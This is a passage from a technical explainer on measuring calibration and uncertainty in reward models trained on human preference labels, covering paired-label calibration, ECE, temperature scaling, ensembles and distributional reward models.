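$$\hat v(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big[p(X)\mid \Phi(X)=\Phi(x)\big]$$

In the example, the correct variance is 0.3², or 0.09. If every prompt really did split 60:40, the correct variance would be 0. Single labels look the same in both cases, with 60% of them favouring A. Labels from two different people on each prompt do not:

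| Two people's labels | Every prompt splits 60:40 | Half split 90:10, half 30:70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 36% | 45% |
| One chooses each | 48% | 30% |
| Both choose B | 16% | 25% |

In the mixed data, the first person's label is a clue to the kind of prompt. If that person chooses A, the prompt is probably one of those that split 90:10, and the second person chooses A 75% of the time instead of 60%. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into an estimate of the variance:

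$$\hat V(A\mid x)=\hat p(A\mid x)\,\big(\hat p(A\mid A,x)-\hat p(A\mid x)\big)$$

Here *p̂(A | A, x)* is the predicted probability that the second person chooses A, given that the first did. The formula gives 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.09, which equals the hidden variance.

Their theorem states that a model calibrated at predicting pairs of labels is also second-order calibrated at predicting the splits. This is because two people label a given prompt independently, so both choose A with probability *p*². Averaging over a group of prompts gives E[*p*²], and subtracting (E[*p*])² gives the variance of *p*. The converse also holds, since each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair predictor. Developers can therefore use the ordinary cross-entropy loss on pairs of labels.

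The paper's title refers to how such a model predicts the second label after seeing the first, like a student looking at a neighbour's answer. Seeing the first label doesn't help a model that already has the right split. After training, the developer can test this without a second annotator by asking the model for the probability of A, asking again with A filled in as the first person's label, and comparing the two probabilities.

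The algebra is the same as for repeats, because the covariance of two labels measures the variance of whatever they share. To measure both how much people differ and how much prompts differ in ways the model misses, a developer needs two labels from the same person on the same pair for the first, and labels from two people on each of many prompts for the second.

If the pair predictor is calibrated, the estimated variance also equals the expected squared error of the prediction. Johnson and colleagues use this to bound individual errors. At most a fraction β of prompts with variance *V* have a true split more than √(*V*/β) away from the prediction. With a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the true splits lie within 10 percentage points of the prediction. With a variance of 0.09, the 95% interval is wider than the full range from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative.

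### Why copying a label doesn't help

A developer with single-label data might try to train a pair predictor by entering each label twice. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, work out what happens in regression, where the label is a number. With two independent measurements per input, the covariance between a model's two predictions isolates the epistemic part of its uncertainty. With one measurement entered twice, it becomes

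$$\mathrm{Cov}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)$$

where both terms are taken over the inputs that the model can't tell apart. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic, so the covariance is just the total uncertainty. In the 60% example, a model trained on copied labels learns that the second label always matches the first. The variance formula then gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, whether every prompt splits 60:40 or the prompts are mixed.

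Johnson and colleagues cite a more general limit. In 2020, the statistician Rina Foygel Barber proved that, without assumptions about the true probabilities, single labels can't show how close a model's predictions are to those probabilities. Single labels can reveal a difference that someone looks for, such as one between prompts about landlords and prompts about flatmates, but they can't rule out differences that nobody has looked for. More single labels therefore can't prove that a reward model trained on them has learned every split correctly, even if it has.

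Two labels per prompt on a separate test set can. For two people's labels *y*₁ and *y*₂, now coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, the average of

$$(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$$

equals the model's average squared error against the true splits. It is 0 if every prompt splits 60:40 and 0.09 in the mixed case, while the single-label version, (*y* − *p̂*)², averages 0.24 in both. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error is under 0.01, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Johnson and colleagues use products like these to widen or narrow a model's error intervals until they are valid, even if the model itself is badly calibrated.

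### How well pair prediction works on real labels

Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, the animal and vehicle pictures with about 50 labels each. They trained image classifiers on a related dataset with three labels per picture, then continued training on half of the CIFAR-10H pictures and kept 5,000 for testing. Their models predicted two random annotators' labels jointly. The competing models received the same two labels as separate examples, so they had as many labels but didn't use the pairing.

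The table compares the better of the two pair predictors with an ensemble of eight networks, which estimates uncertainty from how much the networks' predictions differ. In the harder version of the task, the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added more classes. Calibration error is the gap between predicted variance and actual squared error. All figures are sums over the classes.

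| Task and method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Standard, ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Harder, pair prediction | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |
| Harder, ensemble | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |

The ensemble and the pair predictor predicted the annotators' labels about equally well. But when the task became harder and the errors nearly tripled, the ensemble's predicted variance stayed at 0.014, while the pair predictor's rose with the errors. Among the five methods compared with pair prediction, the ensemble had the lowest calibration error on the standard task. On the harder task, the lowest calibration error among the five was 0.089, eight times that of pair prediction.

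None of the experiments used human preferences between texts. The pair predictors needed a correction because they sometimes overfitted and produced impossible negative variances. In another test, a small language model learned to make statements about the digits of π. Comparing its probabilities with and without a first answer helped filter out false statements, but the resulting confidence measure, which should never exceed 1, occasionally reached 10,000 on malformed answers. A reward model that predicts only A or B has a simpler task than this language model, closer to classifying pictures.

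Pairs of labels also show only how much the splits vary, not the full pattern. Suppose 80% of the prompts split 75:25 and everyone prefers B on the other 20%. The average is again 60% and the variance again 0.09, so pairs of labels would have the same frequencies as in the mix of 90:10 and 30:70. A third label would distinguish the two cases, because all three people would choose A on 34% of prompts here and on 38% in the earlier mix. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalises this to *k* labels per input, which let a developer check *k*-th order calibration. This is ordinary calibration when *k* is 1 and approaches a full account of how the true probabilities vary as *k* grows.

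### Why comparisons don't determine a reward's variance

A Gaussian reward model, like the mean-variance model described earlier, gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards, here with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ now stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang and colleagues point out that this probability stays the same if every mean rises by the same amount, or if every mean and standard deviation grows by the same factor. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the variance, even if the developer knows every split exactly.

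For the flatmate prompt, the 60:40 split fixes only the fraction in the formula, at about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined standard deviation of 10. On a fixed scale of quality, most people would see little difference between the answers in the first case, while many would feel strongly in opposite directions in the second. When annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the scaling factor could differ between prompts. A developer then can't rely on the variances to find the most divisive prompts, unless the network's shared parameters happen to keep them comparable.

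Ordinary scores have a milder form of the same problem. *ResponseRank* notes that they are comparable only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare poems with poems and programs with programs, the labels don't determine whether a poem with a score of 3 is better than a program with a score of 2.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchor labels. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold *t*₁ and a high threshold *t*₂. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then

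$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 16% above the high one. Then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the percentages for another answer are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2, so people disagree about it more. In simulations, a model with two anchors recovered both the means and the variances, but models trained only on comparisons did not.

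The mean-variance model of Zhang and colleagues also set a scale, through its fixed cut-offs for ties and significant preferences. This may be one reason it detected disputed pairs on MultiPref better than the earlier method that learned only from which answer won.

On real datasets, the anchors in Fang and colleagues' method come from another reward model or an AI judge, not from asking many people about each answer. The model or judge scores the answers, and the developer sets the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores, so each answer has one fixed pair of anchor labels. These labels give the rewards a scale but contain no disagreement between people, so any spread the network learns from them reflects how poorly it predicts the other model's scores. Information about how people divide still has to come from the vote shares in the comparisons. The formula also depends on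 the normal distribution. When people split into two sharply opposed camps, the true distribution has two peaks, and a mean and variance describe it badly.

### What assumptions can buy back

Developers can recover some of the missing information by making assumptions, most commonly that similar prompts have similar splits. Pooling relies on this smoothness assumption. Fang and colleagues prove that their estimates of the mean and standard deviation converge to the true values as comparisons and anchor labels accumulate. The proof requires both quantities to vary smoothly with the network's internal representation of the text, so people must divide in almost the same way over any two prompts that the network represents almost identically. A prompt about telling a flatmate that you are moving out uses nearly the same words as one about telling a flatmate to move out, but users might want a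 ready-made message for the first and advice for the second. A model that doesn't distinguish the two prompts will average their splits and may show no sign of uncertainty.

Before training starts, Bayesian methods and ensembles make assumptions about which patterns are plausible. They can produce useful uncertainty estimates from single labels if those patterns include the true one. Johnson and colleagues show how the estimates can fail otherwise, using a problem with one numerical input where the true probability changes slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Even with a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian method) gave low uncertainty estimates in the region where they failed to fit the rapid changes. Evidential deep learning did the opposite, giving high uncertainty estimates in a region where it fitted well. Both errors would show up on a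 test set with two labels per prompt but not on one with single labels.

Knowing who gave each label can also help, even if nobody judges the same pair twice. If one annotator picks the shorter answer on 30 prompts and another picks the longer one on 30 others, they probably belong to groups with different tastes. This works only if each annotator's tastes are similar across prompts, and someone who wants a brief message to a flatmate may want a long explanation of a medical test. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will also look like a member of a group with different tastes. Even when choices between two answers are linked to annotators, they may not be enough to identify the groups. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work by Chidambaram and colleagues in 2025 found that such choices can't identify the hidden groups in a population in their setting, but richer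 feedback, such as rankings of three answers, can.

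## How are a reward model's calibration and uncertainty measured?

A developer can measure a reward model's average calibration with one label per prompt, provided the model wasn't trained on those labels. Testing whether its predicted probabilities match the share of people who prefer each response on a given prompt requires several people to label the same pair of responses. Some reward models also estimate their own uncertainty, and those estimates need separate tests.

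### Tests that need one label per pair

A reliability diagram sorts held-out pairs into bins by the predicted probability that a given answer wins. For each bin, it plots how often that answer won against the average prediction, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a bin holds 200 pairs with an average prediction of 0.9, and the favoured answer won 140 of them. The observed share is 0.7, which is 0.2 below the prediction. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of a share based on 200 pairs is about 0.03. The model gives these pairs a reward margin of about 2.2, but a margin of 0.85 would fit the labels.

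The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of pairs:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\big|$$

Here *n_m* is the number of the *n* pairs that fall in bin *m*, *ȳ_m* is the observed share of wins in that bin, and *p̄_m* is the average prediction. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, the bin above would contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

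Preference datasets often list the winner first, which can ruin this calculation. If the label means "the first answer won", the observed share is 1 in every bin, and a model that correctly predicts 60% appears to be wrong by 40 points. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair twice, the second time with the order and label reversed. The 200 pairs at 0.9 then also appear at 0.1, where the first answer wins 30% of the time. Overconfidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which applies reward learning to control tasks, the preferred item always comes second, so the reliability diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

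The number of bins also affects the result. With wide bins, opposite errors can cancel. If a model is 82% confident on half the pairs in a bin and right on 92% of them, and 98% confident on the other half and right on 88%, the bin's gap is zero. With narrow bins, chance produces gaps even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, testing it on 1,000 pairs gives an ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. Some bins may also be nearly empty if all have equal width. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which tests language-model judges, therefore uses ten bins with equal numbers of comparisons.

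A model can have a low ECE without being informative. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of exactly zero. The Brier score penalises this model, giving it 0.25, because the score also depends on how well the predictions separate wins from losses. If all 200 predictions in the example are 0.9, their Brier score is also 0.25, so overconfidence makes them no better on these pairs than always predicting 50%. Predicting 0.7 would have scored 0.21, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7.

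A histogram of margins shows whether a few extreme scores cause the calibration error. Separate histograms for correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs are most useful, since a margin of 5 is reasonable when one answer is plainly wrong. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) made such plots in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* for reward models trained on several datasets at once. For a LLaMA-based model tested on helpfulness comparisons, the unusually large margins averaged 1.05 on correctly ordered pairs and −0.73 on incorrectly ordered ones. They call this "over-rewarding", but a margin of 1.05 corresponds to only 74% confidence.

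*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model calibrated for full rankings is also calibrated for every pair within them, but that a model calibrated for pairs may not be calibrated for full rankings. Calibration for full rankings is harder to test, because even four answers can be ordered in 24 ways.

The meaning of an ECE depends on what the labels represent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter language model before reward training, 10.6% after training it as a distributional reward model, and 5.2% with an additional training method. The test grouped scores into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. It measures how well confidence matches correctness when each answer has one accepted grade, so a model could score well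 on it and still give the flatmate prompt a 95:5 split.

### Tests that need several labels per pair

When a pair has several labels, a developer can compare the model's prediction with the observed split. Common measures are the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares and the total variation distance, which for two answers is the absolute difference. Sampling noise keeps both above zero on average, even for a perfect prediction. If five people label a pair that splits the population 60:40, the observed share typically misses the true one by 22 points, so a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.048. The product of two people's errors, described in the previous section, avoids this noise.

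Merging each prompt's labels into a majority vote before the test would make a calibrated model look underconfident. If 60% of people prefer A on many prompts like the flatmate one, A wins 98% of the majority votes of 101 people, so a model that correctly predicts 60% would appear 38 points underconfident. Against individual labels, the same model would appear calibrated, because A wins 60% of them on average. Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that ECE is unsound when people disagree, since the majority label isn't a valid reference.

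Another test is whether predicted uncertainty is higher where people disagree more, measured by correlation or by the AUROC for identifying disputed pairs. A reward model can score well on either measure and still be overconfident, so it also needs to pass the comparison with observed splits.

### Repairing calibration after training

Temperature scaling divides every margin by one number *T*, which the developer fits on held-out labels:

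$$\hat p=\sigma(m/T)$$

In the example bin, a *T* of 2.6 reduces the margin from 2.2 to 0.85 and the prediction from 90% to 70%. Platt scaling, *p̂* = σ(*am* + *b*), is slightly more flexible. If *m* is the signed margin between two answers, *b* should be zero so that the probabilities of A beating B and B beating A sum to one.

For language-model judges, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* fits a single factor of this kind. It averages each judge's score gap over both orders of presentation, then finds the factor that makes the averaged gap best predict people's choices. The main fit leaves out comparisons that people called ties, because a tie favors neither answer, and a check includes them with a target of 0.5. Fitting without ties calibrates only the probability that someone will choose a given answer if they have a preference.

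The calibration result for WildReward also depends on Platt scaling. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on how users reacted to chatbot answers in real conversations. A language model sorted each user's next message into one of five levels of satisfaction. After removing the neutral level, they had 186,000 answers, each graded from 1 to 4 on the basis of one user's reaction. The reward model estimates the probability that the grade *y* exceeds each threshold, and its score is the expected grade:

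$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

Differences between WildReward's scores aren't log-odds. On RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark of answer pairs, about half the pairs had a score difference above 0.2, and WildReward chose the right answer in 87% of them. Applying the logistic function to 0.2 would give 55%. Peng and colleagues therefore fitted a Platt scaling on half the benchmark and measured expected calibration error on the other half. The error was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier open reward model. The 2.76% applies to the scaled scores on the benchmark used to fit them. It is good evidence that WildReward's choices are more reliable when the score difference is larger, but it doesn't test whether the scores reflect how users' preferences are split, because the labels record only which answer the benchmark treats as better.

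The best recent study of splits between labellers is from a related classification task. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each labelled by five people. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments. A classifier trained on the majority labels predicted whether each comment was mild, moderate or severe. The researchers tried several fixes to the classifier and, after each one, measured the squared distance between its probabilities and the five people's labels.

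| Version of the classifier | Squared distance from the labels | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a more flexible correction, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a 12-parameter correction, fitted to all labels | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on all labels, then corrected | 0.137 | 70% |
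| Lowest possible, given five labels per comment | 0.069 | 100% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number without any information about disagreement, achieved half of the possible improvement. The 12-parameter correction halved the distance from people's labels but barely changed the macro-F1 score against majority labels, which went from 0.685 to 0.682. On two other datasets, temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement for irony and 27% for abuse, and the more elaborate correction added no further improvement.

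Bisharat and colleagues also tested single labels directly by fitting the 12-parameter correction to one label per comment and then to all five. The distance was 0.146 both times. These conditions are the most favourable for pooling, since thousands of comments determine only 12 numbers. A developer could probably correct an existing reward model's overall level of confidence in the same way, using individual labels on a modest number of new pairs.

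The correction didn't help identify which comments people disagreed about. The classifier's uncertainty detected these comments at about chance level both before correction (AUROC 0.54) and after. Temperature scaling can't improve a reward model's detection of disagreement, because it leaves the order of the margins unchanged. Retraining on all the labels didn't give the classifier group-specific predictions. On the irony data, the retrained classifier fitted both men's and women's labels slightly better than the corrected majority model did, but the difference in fit between the groups was about the same for both models (0.037 and 0.038).

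Temperature scaling may have no effect on policy training that changing β couldn't also produce. The optimal-policy formula contains the reward only as *r*/β, so dividing every score by *T* has the same effect as multiplying β by *T*.

### Estimating what the reward model hasn't learned

Ensembles target epistemic uncertainty. A developer trains *K* reward models that differ in their random starting points, and sometimes in their data, and uses the spread of their scores:

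$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

To save computation, ensemble members often share one language model. Each member may have its own head (a small network on top of the shared model) or its own LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the model's internal layers).

*RewardUQ* trains each head with the usual cross-entropy loss and two additions:

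$$\mathcal{L}_k=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta_k)+\frac{\lambda}{d}\big\|\theta_k-\theta_k^{\mathrm{init}}\big\|^2+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i})+r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)^2$$

where *d* is the number of parameters in a head. The λ term keeps each head near its random starting point, so that the heads stay different from one another. The γ term keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, one head could score A and B at 1 and 0 while another scored them at 11 and 10. They would agree completely about the margin, yet the standard deviation of A's score would be about 7.

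Heads on a frozen language model are also limited by its representations. If the model represents two kinds of prompt identically, each head must give the same output for both, and the ensemble will show no uncertainty about the difference. This limitation may contribute to failures like the one in Johnson and colleagues' image experiments, where an ensemble's uncertainty didn't rise with its errors.

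Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble but uses less compute. The developer trains one model, then scores the same answer repeatedly while randomly switching off some of the model's internal units. The standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* tests a version in which the scores are the implicit rewards of a DPO policy and the dropout comes just before the layer that predicts words.

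A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. If *z* is the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer, the score is θᵀ*z*. The Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a normal distribution around the best-fitting ones. The uncertainty of a score is then

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I$$

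where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ represent the winner and loser of each training pair, and the weight *w_i* equals *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) for the predicted probability *p̂*. The uncertainty is large when an answer has features that rarely differed between the answers in training pairs.

Some researchers set every weight to 1 so that they can update *H* with less computation as labels arrive, and *RewardUQ* does the same. The uncertainty estimate then doesn't depend on how people voted. Suppose 100 training pairs differ by one unit in a single feature. Ignoring the small λ term, the uncertainty of the margin for that difference is 0.1 whether the labels split 60:40 or 99:1. With the proper weights, it would be 0.2 for the 60:40 split and 1.0 for the 99:1 split. The second value is larger because, near 99:1, changing a few labels changes the best-fitting margin a lot.

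### Estimating how much people vary

Mean-variance models are meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each answer a normal distribution of scores. When A wins, the loss is −log *P*(A ≻ B), where *P*(A ≻ B) comes from the Gaussian formula in the previous section.

Their categorical model instead assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Write *a_i* and *b_i* for the probabilities that A and B receive the *i*-th lowest score. The loss is the negative log of the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, counting ties as half:

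$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i>j}a_i b_j+\tfrac12\sum_i a_i b_i\Big)$$

Unlike a normal distribution, this can represent two camps, with half the probability on low scores and half on high ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to represent hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the model's input. The spread can stay wide however many labels the developer collects, because it isn't meant to represent a shortage of data. In a simulation, they numbered the options from 0 to 1. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8. Above 0.8, half the population valued each option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Both models learned wide distributions only for options above 0.8.

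To summarise a whole dataset, they compute

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

where *a* is a randomly chosen answer. A low value means that much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. For the mean-variance model, *r*² was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, 0.77 on its harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined, where the hidden context was which instruction the annotator had followed. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, but they disagreed so much about the helpfulness data that the number is useful only for comparisons within one design. Rescaling all the scores doesn't change *r*², which avoids part of the identification problem described earlier. It still includes differences in average score between prompts, though, and comparisons within a prompt don't determine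 those.

Quantile models predict chosen points of the score distribution, such as the values below which 10%, 50% and 90% of scores fall. Standard quantile regression learns each point from an asymmetric loss. For the 90% point, the loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount. This method requires numerical ratings, not just comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the predicted 90% point can come out below the 50% point and that predictions in the tails are unstable.

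Their alternative uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to produce scores. During training, they add random noise ε to a known rating *r*₀ and train a small network to predict the noise:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(r_t,t,h)-\varepsilon\big\|^2$$

The factor ᾱ_t sets how much of the rating remains at step *t*, and *h* is a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score an answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can have any shape.

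Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion reward model's score distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, in rating points, probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance averaged 0.80, compared with 1.03 when the same overall distribution of ratings was used for every answer. For correctness the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, though on two other distance measures the fixed distribution was slightly closer to people's ratings. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. The comparison didn't include a mean-variance, categorical or quantile model, so it doesn't show that the diffusion design predicts split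 ratings better than those models do.

Those results are for a version trained on 569,000 rated examples. A version trained on comparisons has no ratings to add noise to, so Wang and colleagues give every winner an invented rating of 0.5 and every loser −0.5. On the 1,000 pooled flatmate-like prompts, the ready-made message would have a target of 0.5 in 600 cases and −0.5 in 400. A model that learned this distribution would encode the 60:40 split but not how much people cared, because the gap between winner and loser is always one point. The training also adds a Bradley–Terry loss, which may change the split.

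Researchers can also use single labels to test an uncertainty estimate by discarding the most uncertain decisions and checking whether accuracy improves on the rest. Discarding the diffusion model's most uncertain 30% of helpfulness comparisons on the RMB benchmark raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare this with discarding the pairs with the smallest average margins, which is possible with any reward model. Peng and colleagues used margins alone to reach 87% accuracy on half the RM-Bench pairs, up from 77–78% on all of them.

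### Comparing the methods

Most researchers who use uncertainty estimates adopt one method and judge it by the policy it helps to train. *RewardUQ* instead directly compares four methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty: ensembles of 20 heads, ensembles of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. It uses Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It tests the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

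The settings were tuned on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and the training was repeated on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. Each run lasted one epoch, and the final test was RewardBench.

Each method gives an answer a score *r* and an uncertainty *u*, which form an interval *r* ± *cu*. The constant *c* was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. The highest plausible probability that answer A beats answer B uses the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lowest uses the bottom of A's and the top of B's. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 and *c* = 2, the predicted probability that A beats B is 60%, with bounds of 40% and 77%.

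To test the bounds, *RewardUQ* groups them into bins and penalises only violations. For upper bounds, the expected bound calibration error is

$$\mathrm{EBCE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\max\big(\bar y_m-\bar p^{\,\mathrm{upper}}_m,\,0\big)$$

If the upper bounds in a bin average 77% and the answer wins 80% of the time, the bin's error is 0.03. Lower bounds give the same result because every pair appears in both orders.

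Bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass, so *RewardUQ* adds a ranking score that rewards narrow intervals when the model is right. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Let *T* and *F* now be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and *CT* and *CF* the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

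with α = 0.2 in the experiments. For example, if a model orders 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident about 400 of those and 40 of the others, it scores 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37.

This score can favour a model that reports no uncertainty. If the same model shrank every interval to a point, all its predictions would count as confident and its score would rise to 800/840 − 200/360, or 0.40. During tuning, the researchers therefore first required an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01. But for intervals of zero width, the EBCE is half the ECE, so a model with an ECE below 0.02 could pass both limits without useful intervals.

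No method was consistently best in *RewardUQ*, which concludes that the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered most. Starting from a Skywork reward model improved both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, especially for the head ensemble and the Bayesian layer, which can't change the language model's representations. When they started from an ordinary Qwen3 model, these two methods did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. Most earlier researchers had started from general-purpose language models, which may have hurt their results more than their choice of method did.

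Gains in the ranking score diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. In the calibration diagrams, however, the smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and their few confident predictions were slightly overconfident. Across the experiments, ECE was usually below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, but the head ensemble's bounds were much worse with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

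RewardBench has one label per pair, so these tests can't show whether an interval contains the true split on a given prompt. The model described earlier predicts 60% for every prompt in a mixture of 90:10 and 30:70 prompts. If both bounds of its intervals were also 60%, its ECE and EBCE would be zero, but none of the intervals would contain the true split.

### Does better calibration lead to better policies?

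The early evidence that it does comes from Zeng and colleagues in 2023. They mixed five preference datasets and compared ordinary training with a method called MORE, which chooses how much weight each dataset gets in every training step. If *g_i* is the gradient from dataset *i* on the reward model's final layer, MORE chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

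If one dataset pushes a parameter by 2 and another pushes it by −1, weighting them by one third and two thirds makes the net push zero. The scores therefore grow mainly where the datasets agree.

To test the effect on a policy, Zeng and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answer. The table lists results for ordinary training first and MORE second. Lower perplexity means the policy assigns the test text a higher probability.

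| Base of the reward model | ECE | Perplexity, helpfulness data | Perplexity, harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.018 → 0.011 | 15.3 → 12.7 | 8.2 → 8.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.015 → 0.008 | 16.8 → 13.1 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.028 → 0.014 | 16.9 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 10.0 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reward models with lower ECE work better for alignment, since the two methods had similar accuracy. The policies improved on the helpfulness data but got worse on the harmlessness data. Better calibration is also unlikely to have caused the improvement, because picking the best of four answers uses only the order of their scores. Multiplying every score by ten would make the ECE much worse but produce the same policy. MORE must have changed which answers scored highest. Zeng and colleagues caution that they tested only this way of training a policy.

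Later comparisons also have difficulty isolating the effect of calibration. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs that a reward model selected from the policy's own answers. The policy's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. WildReward had the lower ECE, but it was also more accurate on RM-Bench Normal. The selection again depended only on which answers scored highest and lowest. Thies and colleagues find that reward models' calibration correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy, so comparing two reward models will seldom separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. They leave the effects of miscalibration on policies to future work.

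*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures calibration on the policy's own answers during training, which benchmark tests can't do. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. These estimates were compared with an answer key that the judge hadn't seen, for 25,600 answers per run. The calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for an ordinary judge built on the same language model. Its calibration therefore held up reasonably well as the policy changed. The calibrated judge also separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943. The better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because for some groups of answers neither judge gave the policy a usable signal.

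## What labels should a fixed budget buy?

A developer who mainly wants a reward model to pick the better answer should usually buy one label per prompt for as many prompts as possible. Learning how people disagree also requires several labels on some prompts, but a small share of the budget can pay for those. Much of the evidence comes from image and text classification, where most items have a correct label, so it only partly applies to preferences.

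### Three uses for 12,000 labels

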